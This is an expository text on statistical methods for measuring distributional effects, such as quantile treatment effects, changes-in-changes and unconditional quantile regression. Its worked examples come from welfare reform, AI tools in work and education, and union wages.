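Connecticut's Jobs First programme let women on welfare keep full benefits until their earnings reached the poverty line, but limited most of them to 21 months of benefits. The old rules had no time limit and cut benefits as earnings rose. Bitler and colleagues compared about 2,400 women under each set of rules.

After recipients began reaching the time limit, average quarterly income (earnings, cash welfare and food stamps combined) was $2,733 under the old rules and only $14 higher under Jobs First. The percentiles of income changed much more than the average.

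| Percentile of quarterly income | Old rules | Jobs First | Quantile treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20th | $200 | $150 | −$50 |
| 30th | $1,300 | $1,000 | −$300 |
| 40th | $1,900 | $1,800 | −$100 |
| 50th | $2,350 | $2,400 | +$50 |
| 60th | $2,850 | $3,050 | +$200 |
| 70th | $3,500 | $3,800 | +$300 |
| 80th | $4,500 | $4,650 | +$150 |
| 90th | $5,900 | $5,900 | $0 |

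Losses in the lower part of the distribution offset gains in the upper part. This went against a common conclusion at the time that welfare reform had harmed few recipients, if any.

Each observation is one woman's income in one quarter, so the 30th percentile describes a low-income quarter, not necessarily a poor woman. Because a woman's income is similar from quarter to quarter, Bitler and colleagues resampled women with all their quarters when they bootstrapped. They reported pointwise 90% intervals but also tested whole stretches of the curve. If the programme had no effect, a loss of at least $300 somewhere between the 19th and 38th percentiles would occur only about 2% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence, but somewhat weaker than it looks, because the stretch they tested closely matches the one where the estimates were negative.

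A single percentile can easily mislead. In the first seven quarters, before the time limit, the estimates for earnings were negative from the 88th percentile to the 97th, but only the 92nd was significant in a two-sided test. A similar test to the earlier one put the probability of an equally large drop by chance at 7% if it stopped at the 96th percentile and 11% if it included the 97th. Economic theory had predicted a fall there, so it may well be real, but the data alone don't establish it.

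In a follow-up paper, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes checked whether subgroup averages could explain the quantile effects. They simulated earnings, assuming that each person experienced their subgroup's average effect, but the simulation reproduced the quantile effects poorly.

### Why a quantile effect is not a personal effect

Different people may hold the same rank with and without the treatment, as in the four-person firm described earlier, so a $300 drop at the 30th percentile doesn't show that a woman at that rank lost $300.

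The personal reading requires rank invariance, meaning that each person would hold the same rank in the distribution with and without the system. AI tools could easily break this condition, because the handler who is best at settling claims unaided may not be the best at checking an assistant's drafts.

Even without rank invariance, a negative quantile effect means that the treatment made some people worse off, as Bitler and colleagues point out, but it does not show how many. A flat curve does not rule out such harm, because quantile effects tend to understate how much individual effects vary. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) gives the mathematical result that the average squared quantile effect is never larger than the average squared individual effect. In the four-person firm, these averages are 0 and 100 respectively.

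Strict rank invariance is hard to believe because luck affects ranks. Dong and Shen imagine a student and an exact clone sitting the same test. Their scores would probably differ a little even if both were treated the same. Rank similarity is a weaker condition that allows for this, requiring only that a person's chances of landing at each rank are the same with and without the system. A person's expected effect is then an average of the quantile effects, weighted by that person's chances of being at each quantile.

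Nobody sees the same person's rank both with and without the system, so a direct test is impossible. But rank similarity has a consequence that an evaluator can check, which is that people with the same baseline characteristics should have the same spread of ranks in both groups. In a randomised trial, Dong and Shen's test works like this:

1. Find the chosen quantiles, such as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, separately in each group.
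2. Mark whether each person falls at or below each quantile of their own group.
3. For each type of person, compare the share marked in the two groups.
4. Test all the differences together, allowing for the fact that the quantiles are themselves estimates.

In the four-person firm, Ana has the lowest output without the system and Ben has the lowest with it. Ana is new and Ben is experienced, so the share of new staff who are in the bottom quarter drops from a half to zero. In a large sample, a drop like this would reveal the change in ranks. If Ana and Ben were both new, the share would be a half with or without the system, and the test would not detect the change. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for rank similarity, especially when the recorded characteristics barely predict the outcome.

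Studies that have run such tests give little reason to assume that ranks stay the same. Dong and Shen strongly rejected rank similarity for both men and women in a large US job-training programme. Men's ranks changed throughout the earnings distribution, while women's changed mainly near the bottom. As a check, they repeated the test with age as the outcome, which training cannot affect, and found no change in ranks. Frandsen and Lefgren (2018), in *Testing Rank Similarity*, found that changes in rank could be important in Tennessee's experiment with smaller school classes.

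The assumption matters even to evaluators who aren't interested in individuals. When people choose whether to use a system, some methods rely on rank similarity to estimate quantile effects for the whole population. *On Quantile Treatment Effects, Rank Similarity, and Variation of Instrumental Variables* (2025) describes this approach as prevalent. The calculation for the insurer's persuaded group doesn't need that assumption, but it covers only those people.

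### Precision in the tails

The people who can least afford a loss are often at the bottom of the distribution, where estimates are least precise. For a group of n people, the standard error of the quantile q at share τ is approximately

standard error = √(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q),

where f(q) is the density, a measure of how tightly outcomes cluster around q. Where outcomes are sparse, the next person up or down the ranking is far away, so a few extra people on one side can move the quantile a long way.

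If an outcome has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1) and each group has 1,000 people, the standard error of one group's median is √(0.25/1,000), or 0.0158, divided by the density at the median, 0.399. The result is 0.040. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' medians is √2 times as large, or 0.056. At the 1st percentile, the numerator falls to 0.0031, but the density falls proportionally more, to 0.027, so the standard error of the difference rises to 0.167.

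| Effect on | Standard error of the difference | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | People per group needed to match the median's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.056 | 0.16 | 1,000 |
| 5th percentile | 0.095 | 0.26 | about 2,800 |
| 1st percentile | 0.167 | 0.47 | about 8,900 |

The first two columns of numbers are in standard deviations of the outcome, and the detection column assumes a test at the usual 5% significance level. With 1,000 people per group, a trial would have about a 50% chance of detecting a drop of a third of a standard deviation at the 1st percentile. Effects at the top of the distribution are even harder to detect for income and other outcomes with long upper tails. Bitler and colleagues left the 98th and 99th percentiles off their graphs because the estimates were so noisy.

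The standard error of a threshold effect has a simpler formula because the effect is a difference between two shares. If 5% of people fall below the threshold, the standard error is about one percentage point with 1,000 people per group. The trial could usually detect a rise from 5% to about 8%, but a rise from 5% to 6% would be hard to tell from chance. Both formulas assume that people's outcomes are independent, so a trial that assigns whole teams needs more people than the formulas suggest.

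### Using baseline data to narrow the bands

Randomly assigned groups are never identical. Before assignment, women in Connecticut's Jobs First group had earned $107 less per quarter than women in the control group. Bitler and colleagues reweighted the sample using earlier earnings, benefits and demographic characteristics, which cut the gap to about $1.

Byambadalai and colleagues make a similar correction with machine learning. For each threshold, they train a model for each group to predict from baseline data whether a person's outcome will be at or below that threshold. The corrected share is the group's actual share, minus the average prediction for that group, plus the average prediction for everyone in the trial. Suppose 14% of handlers with access settle 30 claims or fewer. If the model's average prediction is 12% for handlers with access and 11% for all handlers, chance has put slightly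 too many slow handlers in the group with access, and the corrected share is 14% − 12% + 11% = 13%.

Each prediction has to come from a model trained on other people, because a flexible model can partly memorise the outcomes in its training data. Byambadalai and colleagues therefore split the sample into several parts and predict outcomes in each part with a model trained on the rest. A poor model makes the correction less useful, but it does not bias the estimate. The estimate still compares the population with and without access. Unconditional quantile regression instead estimates how small changes in people's characteristics would move a quantile.

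The gain from adjusting for baseline data depends on how well those data predict the outcome, and most of the evidence concerns average effects. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eight large social experiments in which adjustment cut variance by a median of about 25%, equivalent to having a third more participants. It also cites a comparison across 50 medical trials, where the median cut was 13% for continuous outcomes and 5% for yes-or-no outcomes, and machine learning did no better than simple linear regression. Crossing a threshold is a yes-or-no outcome, so the 5% figure may be the better guide to threshold effects.

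Arbour and colleagues tested whether a language model's predictions of people's responses could make estimates more precise, and found modest gains. The gains were larger in studies that gave the model plenty of text. They recommend including the predictions as another variable in an ordinary regression, which shrinks their weight towards zero when they are useless. Using the predictions at full weight can make an estimate less precise.

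### When humans rate only some of the outcomes

Human ratings are expensive, so an evaluator may have an AI judge score every answer and ask people to rate a small sample. The judge's scores alone could mislead, because they may be too high overall or higher for answers written in a certain style.

The human sample can correct for this. For example, the judge might mark 12% of all answers from a new system as poor. In a random sample of those answers, the judge marks 13% as poor and human raters mark 16%. The judge's figure for the sample is three points too low, so the evaluator adds three points to the 12% and gets a corrected share of 15%. The evaluator then corrects the old system's share in the same way and subtracts it from the new system's.

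Hirata and colleagues developed a more precise version. They train models to predict the human rating from the judge's score and the baseline data, apply these models to every answer, and use the actual human ratings to correct the models' errors. The judge doesn't need to be accurate or even use the same scale as the human raters, though a useless judge adds no precision. Every answer must have some chance of being rated by a human, and the choice of which answers to rate must depend only on recorded information.

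The same approach could use an earlier score, available for all staff, to correct the results of a delayed test of unaided skill that only some of them take. But if staff choose whether to take the test, those who have lost skills might stay away for unrecorded reasons, and the correction would fail.

### A learning experiment in which the middle moved

Contractor and Reyes applied a threshold analysis to 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Half of the lab sessions, chosen at random, allowed AI and provided a ChatGPT account. About 70% of the students in those sessions used AI. Everyone then answered five questions without help.

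AI access raised the average score by 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations), from 56.3% in the control group. The test had five questions and therefore only six possible scores, so it makes sense to compare the share of students who reached each score. Students with access were 8.3 percentage points more likely to get at least 40% and 10.6 percentage points more likely to get at least 60%. The estimates for higher scores were positive but smaller. Contractor and Reyes conclude that access moved the middle of the distribution to the right and left the tails largely unchanged.

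The average gain is better established than the shape of the shift. Its p-value is 0.021, while the p-values for the effects at the individual thresholds of 40% and 60% are 0.071 and 0.094. The effects in the tails are even less certain. With about 105 students per group, a difference between two shares near 10% has a standard error of about four points, so the share of very low scores could have changed by several points without the experiment detecting it. At the top, students who would have answered everything correctly anyway had no room to improve.

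Some of the gain may not have been learning, because students with AI access broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for 17–22% of the effect. On a ten-question test a week later, nobody broke the rules, and students with earlier access still scored 3.9 points higher, or 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.068). The largest threshold effect was again in the middle, where the share scoring at least 60% rose by 9.8 percentage points.

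Among students who used the AI, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work for them. A week later, those who worked with it scored 0.24 standard deviations above the control group and those who had it do the work scored 0.24 below, although neither difference was significant at the 5% level. Students chose how to use the AI, so these results may partly reflect existing differences between the students.

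## Measuring the shift when access was not randomised

Most organisations switch an AI system on for everyone at once, or start with teams that a manager has picked. Comparing those teams with the rest, or comparing one team's outcomes before and after the switch, does not isolate the system's effect. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons and, under stronger assumptions, can estimate the effect on the whole distribution of outcomes.

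### Difference-in-differences for an average

Suppose the insurer had given its claims assistant to everyone in its Leeds office in January and to nobody in Cardiff. Average weekly claims then rise from 28 to 32 in Leeds and from 40 to 44 in Cardiff. The estimate is the change in Leeds minus the change in Cardiff:

(32 − 28) − (44 − 40) = 0.

Cardiff's average rose, perhaps because both offices received new software. The calculation assumes that the Leeds average would have risen by the same amount without the assistant, an assumption called parallel trends. Cardiff's higher starting point doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only changes. The calculation also assumes that staff did not change how they worked in anticipation of the launch. If both assumptions hold, the result is the average effect on the Leeds handlers, though Cardiff's handlers might respond differently.

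Evaluators usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier periods. This is useful evidence, but something else could still have changed in one office in January.

To study the distribution, the evaluator needs to know how outcomes in Leeds would have been spread after January without the assistant. The evaluator can estimate this from the distributions in Leeds before January and in Cardiff before and after. The table shows those three distributions for five handlers in each office, ranked from slowest to fastest in each period, along with two estimates for Leeds without the assistant.

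| Rank | Cardiff before | Cardiff after | Leeds before | Leeds after, with assistant | Leeds without assistant, quantile by quantile | Leeds without assistant, changes-in-changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 32 | 20 | 22 | 22 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 44 | 30 | 34 | 34 | 32 |
| 4 | 50 | 56 | 30 | 36 | 36 | 32 |
| 5 | 60 | 68 | 40 | 48 | 48 | 44 |
| Average | 40 | 44 | 28 | 32 | 32 | 29.6 |

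### Threshold by threshold

One approach is to apply difference-in-differences to the share of people at or below a fixed value. Before January, 80% of the Leeds handlers settled 30 claims or fewer. In Cardiff that share fell from 40% to 20%, so the expected share in Leeds without the assistant was 80 − 20 = 60%. The actual share was 40%, which suggests the assistant cut it by 20 points.

For a single threshold, this needs only the usual parallel-trends assumption, applied to a share instead of an average. Tracing the whole curve requires a separate parallel-trends assumption at each threshold (*Estimating treatment effects with a unified semi-parametric difference-in-differences approach*, 2025). In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show that these assumptions can all hold only if, essentially, one part of the population is as good as randomly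 assigned between the groups and outcomes in the other part have a stable distribution over time. For example, half the workers might be young people whose pay changes over the years but is alike in both groups, while the other half are older people whose pay differs between the groups but never changes.

The data can sometimes show that the assumption is wrong. In the example, the expected share of Leeds handlers settling 44 claims or fewer is 100%, but the expected share settling 50 or fewer is 80%, which is impossible because everyone in the first group is also in the second. Roth and Sant'Anna turned this idea into a formal test and applied it to American states that raised their minimum wage. For the period from 2007 to 2015, the method implied a negative number of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour, and the test firmly rejected the assumption. When the period started in 2010 instead,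 the test did not reject it. Passing the test doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

*A simple distributional difference-in-differences estimator for univariate and bivariate outcomes* (2024) avoids estimating shares below 0% or above 100% by assuming parallel trends on a transformed scale, such as log odds. This assumption differs from parallel trends in the shares themselves and needs its own justification.

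### Quantile by quantile

Another approach adds Cardiff's change at each rank to the Leeds starting value at the same rank. The fastest handler in Cardiff went from 60 claims to 68, so the method predicts that the fastest in Leeds would have gone from 40 to 48 without the assistant. The actual figure was also 48. The actual and predicted figures match at every other rank too, so this method finds no effect.

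This method assumes that people at the same rank in different offices would have experienced the same change in the number of claims. Athey and Imbens (2002), in *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-In-Differences Models*, explain that this assumption suits groups of similar people who work under different conditions. For smooth outcomes, the average of the expected values always matches ordinary difference-in-differences. But the method can produce impossible results, in which a higher rank has a lower expected value.

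### Changes-in-changes

The changes-in-changes method, which Athey and Imbens (2006) published in *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences Models*, matches people by their starting outcome instead of their rank. For the fastest Leeds handler, it works like this:

1. Take the handler's output before January, which was 40 claims.
2. Find where 40 falls in Cardiff's distribution before January. Three of the five handlers there settled 40 or fewer, so it is the 60th percentile.
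3. Find the 60th percentile in Cardiff after January, which is 44.
4. Use 44 as the expected value for Leeds without the assistant.

In symbols, the expected value for someone who started at y is

k(y) = F⁻¹(Cardiff after)[F(Cardiff before)(y)],

where F is the cumulative curve, as before, and F⁻¹ turns a share back into a value. Doing this for all five Leeds handlers gives 20, 20, 32, 32 and 44. The actual figures are 20, 22, 34, 36 and 48, so the quantile treatment effects are 0, 2, 2, 4 and 4 claims. The average effect is 2.4, where the other two calculations gave zero.

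The two methods give different results because they use different figures for what the fastest Leeds handler would have gained without the AI. The quantile-by-quantile method uses eight claims, the gain at the top of the Cardiff office, where the starting figure was 60. Changes-in-changes uses four, the gain for a Cardiff starting figure of 40, which matches the starting point in Leeds. To choose between them, an evaluator has to know what else was happening at the time. Matching on the starting figure makes more sense if new software saved a little time on every claim, while matching on rank would be better if each office had introduced a bonus for its top performer.

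Changes-in-changes has three main assumptions:

- Without the system, the outcome depends only on the period and on an underlying trait such as skill. More skill always means a higher outcome, and equal skill gives the same outcome in either group.
- The mix of skill within each group stays the same over time.
- The control group's starting values cover the treated group's. If someone in Leeds had settled 15 claims a week, nobody in Cardiff could show what would have happened to them.

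The method doesn't require people to keep the same rank from one period to the next, and its quantile effects are not effects on individual people. It works best with continuous outcomes. When many people share the same value, the data give only a range of possible effects unless the evaluator adds another assumption.

An evaluator who studies only one feature of the distribution can assume less. In *Parallel Trends as a Spectrum*, Schindl, Fry and colleagues (2026) divide a distribution into its average, spread, asymmetry and finer details. They measure spread as half the expected gap between two people picked at random. To estimate the effect on spread, an evaluator needs to assume parallel trends only for the spread, even if the averages would have moved apart. Schindl and colleagues argue that assuming parallel trends for the entire distribution is often unrealistic.

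### AI study materials in an economics course

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, used the threshold and quantile methods to study a compulsory first-year economics course at a UK business school. In 2024/25, students received AI-generated podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides for the macroeconomics half of the course. A tutor had checked all of these against the course documents. The microeconomics half had no comparable materials, and neither half had any the year before.

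Each half of the exam is marked out of 50, so the 170 students (85 a year) received 340 marks in total. A mark of 30 is 60%, the boundary for an upper-second degree, which many UK employers look for.

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark, macroeconomics | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |
| Average mark, microeconomics | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Students below 30, macroeconomics | 20 of 85 | 9 of 85 | −12.9 points |
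| Students below 30, microeconomics | 6 of 85 | 16 of 85 | +11.8 points |

The average effect is 0.73 + 1.61 = 2.34 marks. The effect on the share below the boundary is a fall of 12.9 + 11.8 = 24.7 percentage points, or 21 students. At the 10th percentile the gain is 11 marks (95% interval 5 to 13). At the 20th it is 5 marks, but the interval includes zero. From the 30th upwards the estimates are close to zero. About three-quarters of the average gain comes from the bottom fifth of the distribution.

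Dang and Nguyen checked whether a few very low macroeconomics marks in 2023/24 explained these results. Removing the three lowest scorers reduces the average effect to 1.88 marks, and removing eight reduces it to 1.41, which is not statistically significant. The threshold effect stays between 19.9 and 22.9 points and remains significant. This is expected, because the threshold effect does not depend on how far below 30 a mark falls.

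That check doesn't help with the microeconomics marks, which account for nearly half of the threshold effect. The number of students scoring below 30 in microeconomics rose from 6 to 16, and the estimate assumes that the same would have happened in macroeconomics without the materials. Students may instead have neglected microeconomics to spend time on the new podcasts and guides. If so, the loss in microeconomics would look like a benefit in macroeconomics. Each student's two marks became more alike, which is the opposite of what shifting effort should produce, but the change was not significant. Dang and Nguyen accept that this explanation is possible.

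The exam papers are a smaller worry, because the same examiner wrote both years' papers in one round, which makes it less likely that one half became harder relative to the other. But with only one earlier year, nobody can check whether results on the two halves normally moved in parallel, and the two cohorts had no students in common. The margins of error are also probably too small. Athey and Imbens cite a warning that standard calculations can understate uncertainty when a study has few groups and something unusual may affect one of them. Here, only one half of one course in one year received the materials, and a larger number of students would not change that.

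A test comparing the whole distribution of macroeconomics marks in the two years showed no significant difference (p = 0.274). This test is poor at detecting changes confined to one end of the distribution, and it does not use the microeconomics marks. The spread of macroeconomics marks fell significantly, from a standard deviation of 7.09 to 5.03. Together, the results make a gain among weaker students plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

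The estimated effect depends on the assumed trend. Adding the 11.8-point rise in microeconomics to the 23.5% below 30 in macroeconomics gives an expected share of 35.3% without the materials. If the odds had moved in parallel instead of the share, the expected share would be about 48% and the effect a fall of 38 points.

Athey and Imbens describe a reversed version of changes-in-changes that suits this design better than the ordinary one, because every student sat both halves. The ordinary version assumes that the same kinds of people are present in both years, which makes it awkward to use here. The reversed version would use the 2023/24 marks to find which macroeconomics mark has the same rank as each microeconomics mark, then apply that conversion to the 2024/25 microeconomics marks.

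Even a perfect estimate would describe the materials and the tutor's checks together. Separating them would require giving some students unchecked versions.

### Launches that reach everyone

ChatGPT became available to every university at once in November 2022, so researchers have compared courses where AI could do much of the graded work with courses where it could do less. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) found that the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with more writing and coding. In *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd found the largest gains among weaker students at an Israeli university.

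A third study shows how much such results can depend on the years before the launch. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, had grades going back to 2016, but the pandemic had disrupted teaching and marking from 2020 to 2022. They estimated the effect of AI twice, first assuming that the pandemic's effects disappeared after 2022 and then assuming that they persisted in full. The effect on average grades was indistinguishable from zero in the first case and small but positive in the second. The share of A and B grades appeared to rise, but this result was not robust under both assumptions. The researchers drew conclusions only where the two sets of estimates agreed, which is a sensible rule for any evaluator whose earlier data were disrupted. They could still rule out a rise in average grades of more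 than 0.11 points on a four-point scale.

Sometimes a company's own rules create a control group. Google bars its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, from referring to adult content, although ordinary search results include it. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) used this rule to study Reddit, a site of discussion communities. They compared 70,683 general communities with 34,329 adult ones before and after Google expanded the summaries to six more countries in August 2024. Daily comments in the general communities rose by an average of 12.6, or 12%, relative to the adult ones.

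Zhang and colleagues then averaged each community's comments before and after the expansion and applied changes-in-changes.

| Percentile of communities | Comments a day before | Extra comments a day | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 0.06 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 40th | 1.39 | 0.9 | 64% |
| 50th | 3.27 | 2.1 | 63% |
| 70th | 17.64 | 6.0 | 34% |
| 80th | 48.39 | 9.4 | 19% |
| 90th | 171.73 | 35.3 | 21% |

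These are percentiles of communities, so they don't show which users gained. The results also depend heavily on the assumption of parallel trends. The average effect on comments stays significant only if departures from parallel trends after the launch were no more than 30% as large as the biggest one before it. General communities had already begun to gain on adult ones before August, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the American launch in May. The effect declined after Google released AI Mode, a conversational form of search, worldwide in August 2025, and by November it was indistinguishable from zero.

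### Absolute and proportional effects

The Reddit results support opposite conclusions about inequality, depending on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Adding the estimated effects to the starting levels widens the gap between the 40th and 90th percentiles from 170 comments a day to 205, but reduces the 90th percentile from 124 times the 40th to 91 times. Absolute gains show where most of the new activity went, and were largest in busy communities. Whether smaller communities were catching up depends on proportional gains, which peaked in the middle. The quietest communities lagged on both measures, with a 10% gain at the 20th percentile compared with 21% at the 90th.

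Reporting both kinds of effect solves that problem, because they describe the same change. The parallel-trends assumption poses a harder problem because it depends on the scale. Average daily comments in adult communities fell from 32.3 to 28.8, a drop of 3.4 comments or 11%. The estimate of 12.6 assumes that general communities would also have lost 3.4 comments. If they would have lost 11% instead, the effect would be about 20 comments. The two assumptions cannot both be right when the groups start at different levels and the control group changes. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) notes that the two estimates can even have opposite signs.

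The choice can also determine whether a study finds an effect. Kentucky once raised disability benefits for high earners but not for low earners, and researchers asked whether this kept injured workers off work longer. Athey and Imbens reanalysed the data in the supplement to their 2006 article. Before the change, high earners were off work for an average of 11.2 weeks and low earners for 6.3. When Athey and Imbens assumed parallel trends in weeks, they estimated an effect of 0.95 weeks, well within the margin of error. When they assumed parallel trends in the logarithm of weeks, which roughly means equal percentage changes, they estimated that absences lengthened by about 20%, and the effect was clearly significant.

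Changes-in-changes does not require choosing a scale, because its assumptions hold equally well in weeks, logarithms or any other scale that keeps the values in the same order. Its estimate for Kentucky was close to the one in logarithms, but it relied on an extra assumption because the records were in whole weeks and many workers had the same value. Without that assumption, the average effect on the logarithm of weeks could be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.58, and the lower figure was not significantly different from zero.

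## Unconditional quantile regression

A firm that has given an AI assistant to a quarter of its workers, and is deciding whether to give it to others, may want to know how output across the whole workforce would change if a few more workers had it. Quantile treatment effects don't measure this change, because they compare outcomes if everyone had access with outcomes if no one did.

For averages, one regression coefficient covers both the effect on the people who get access and the effect of wider coverage. If access is random and raises output by one ticket an hour on average, giving it to another 10% of the workforce raises the firm's average by 0.1 tickets an hour. Quantiles don't work this way, because a worker who speeds up changes the firm's median only by crossing it. *Unconditional Quantile Regressions* (Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux, 2009) gets around this by transforming the outcome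 so that its average equals the quantile, and then running an ordinary regression.

### How much one person moves a quantile

The transformation uses the influence function, which measures how a statistic changes when a population gains a few people with a given outcome. Suppose newcomers with outcome y make up a small share ε of the new population. The influence of y is the limit of the change in the statistic divided by ε, as ε approaches zero. For the mean, it is y minus the mean. If a firm's workers close an average of 10 tickets an hour, and newcomers who close 15 then make up 1% of the workforce, the average rises by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 tickets an hour.

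The effect of newcomers on a quantile depends only on which side of it they fall. If the median is 10 tickets an hour, a newcomer who closes 40 raises it no more than one who closes 11.

Let q be the quantile at share τ. If the newcomers are all above q, the share of people at or below it falls by ετ, and the quantile has to rise until it has passed enough people to make up the difference. The density f(q) is the share of people per unit of outcome around q, so the rise is ετ/f(q). If the newcomers are all at or below q, the share rises by ε(1 − τ), and the quantile falls by ε(1 − τ)/f(q). One formula covers both cases:

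influence of y on q = (τ − 1{y ≤ q}) / f(q),

where 1{y ≤ q} equals 1 if y is q or lower and 0 otherwise. Adding the quantile itself gives the recentered influence function, or RIF:

RIF(y; q) = q + (τ − 1{y ≤ q}) / f(q).

The mean of the RIF is q. A share τ of people have outcomes of q or lower, so 1{y ≤ q} averages τ and the fraction averages zero.

This makes regression possible. The average RIF among workers with access and the average among those without, weighted by group size, add up to the quantile for the whole firm, but a weighted average of the two groups' medians need not equal the firm's median.

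### The four steps

1. Find the quantile q in the whole sample, with and without access together.
2. Estimate the density at q, usually with a kernel method, which counts the outcomes near q and gives the nearest ones the most weight.
3. Replace each person's outcome with its RIF. This takes only two values, one for people above q and one for everyone else.
4. Regress the RIF on access and any control variables.

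Suppose a randomly chosen quarter of a support team has an AI assistant. The median for the whole team is 10 tickets an hour, and 56% of workers with the assistant exceed it, compared with 48% of those without. The density at the median is 0.16, so about 1.6% of workers fall within any interval of 0.1 tickets an hour near the median.

The RIF is 10 + 0.5/0.16 = 13.125 for workers above the median and 10 − 0.5/0.16 = 6.875 for the rest. It averages 10.375 among workers with access and 9.875 among those without, so the coefficient on access is 0.5. A shorter calculation gives the same answer:

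(0.56 − 0.48) / 0.16 = 0.5.

The numerator is the gap between the two groups in the share above a fixed value, much like a threshold effect. Dividing this gap by the density converts it into a number of tickets.

For a yes/no variable such as access, the coefficient is the rate at which the quantile moves as coverage rises. Increasing coverage from 25% to 35% should therefore raise the team's median by about 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 tickets an hour. A direct calculation gives the same result. At 35% coverage, the share of workers above 10 tickets would be 0.35 × 56% + 0.65 × 48% = 50.8%. The median has to move past the extra 0.8% of workers, which at a density of 0.16 means a rise of 0.05 tickets.

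For a continuous variable, such as hours of training, the coefficient describes how the quantile changes if everyone gets slightly more. Firpo and colleagues also give two alternatives to the linear regression in step 4: a logistic regression and a more flexible model. All three gave very similar results in their application. The method extends to other statistics that have an influence function, including the variance and the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. Analysts can also use it to decompose a change in a distribution.

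### Small extensions and full deployments

In the support team, the difference between the two groups' medians would also be about 0.5 if outcomes were equally dense around the median in both groups. The two kinds of effect can differ much more in the tails, even in a perfect experiment.

In *Quantile regression estimands and models*, Borgen, Haupt and Wiborg (2022) simulated giving a random third of the population a treatment that raised each recipient's outcome by exactly 4. The overall mean rose by 1.3, as expected, but the 5th percentile rose by 0.8 and the 95th by 2.0. After the treatment, treated people made up more than a third of those near the top and less than a third of those near the bottom, so the treatment raised the 95th percentile more than the 5th.

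The further calculations in the table assume that untreated outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. This assumption reproduces the simulated changes of 0.8 and 2.0.

| | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile treatment effect (everyone treated, compared with no one) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Change in the overall quantile when coverage goes from zero to a third | 0.8 | 2.0 |
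| Unconditional quantile regression coefficient at one-third coverage | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Gain from covering everyone else, predicted from the coefficient | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Actual gain from covering everyone else | 3.2 | 2.0 |

An evaluator who read the coefficients as effects on individuals would conclude that the treatment helped those at the top more, although it helped everybody equally. Multiplying the coefficients by the remaining two-thirds of coverage would also give the wrong prediction for a full rollout. It predicts a larger gain at the top, but the larger gain would be at the bottom, because each coefficient is a slope at the current level of coverage and the slope changes as coverage grows.

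Borgen and colleagues argue that researchers often make this mistake. In several studies, researchers used unconditional quantile regression to test whether motherhood costs high-earning women more than low-earning women, which is a question about quantile treatment effects. When Borgen and colleagues estimated both kinds of effect for motherhood, the results were similar. The results differed greatly in two other examples, on family background and on the lasting effects of unemployment.

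### Ranks among similar people and ranks among everyone

A conditional quantile is a quantile among people who share certain characteristics, while an unconditional quantile is a quantile of the whole population. Ordinary quantile regression, which goes back to work by Roger Koenker and colleagues in the 1970s, estimates effects on conditional quantiles. Without control variables there is no difference between the two, so in a randomised trial ordinary quantile regression gives the usual quantile treatment effects.

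Once a regression controls for education and experience, its 90th percentile refers to people who earn a lot compared with others who have the same education and experience. Someone at the 90th percentile among inexperienced school dropouts may earn less than the median worker overall. Borgen, Haupt and Wiborg (2026) point out in *A New Framework for Estimation of Unconditional Quantile Treatment Effects* that each extra control therefore changes the meaning of the estimate. Adding a control to an ordinary regression for the average doesn't cause this problem.

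Firpo and colleagues compared the two methods using 266,956 observations of American men's hourly wages from 1983 to 1985. Both regressions estimated the effect of union membership on the logarithm of wages, controlling for education, experience, race and marriage. An effect of 0.01 is a wage difference of about 1%.

| Percentile | Unconditional quantile regression | Conditional quantile regression |
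|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.195 | 0.288 |
| 50th | 0.337 | 0.195 |
| 90th | −0.135 | 0.088 |

The conditional estimates fall steadily from the lower to the higher quantiles. Among men with similar characteristics, the 10th percentile of wages was much higher for union members than for non-members, but the 90th was only slightly higher. Union members' wages were therefore less spread out than those of comparable non-members.

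The unconditional estimates imply that a ten-percentage-point increase in union membership would raise the 10th percentile of all men's wages by about 2% and the median by about 3.4%, while lowering the 90th percentile by about 1.4%. More unionisation would therefore increase wage inequality in the lower half of the distribution and reduce it in the upper half.

The conditional estimates miss part of this because they leave out the wage gap that unions create between members and otherwise similar non-members. Firpo and colleagues explain that this gap and the narrower spread among members both raise low wages but have opposite effects on high wages. They also note that the unconditional estimates fit what happened later, when American wage inequality fell in the lower part of the distribution and rose in the upper part as union membership declined. The conditional estimates do not account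 for that pattern, though other things were also changing wages at the time.

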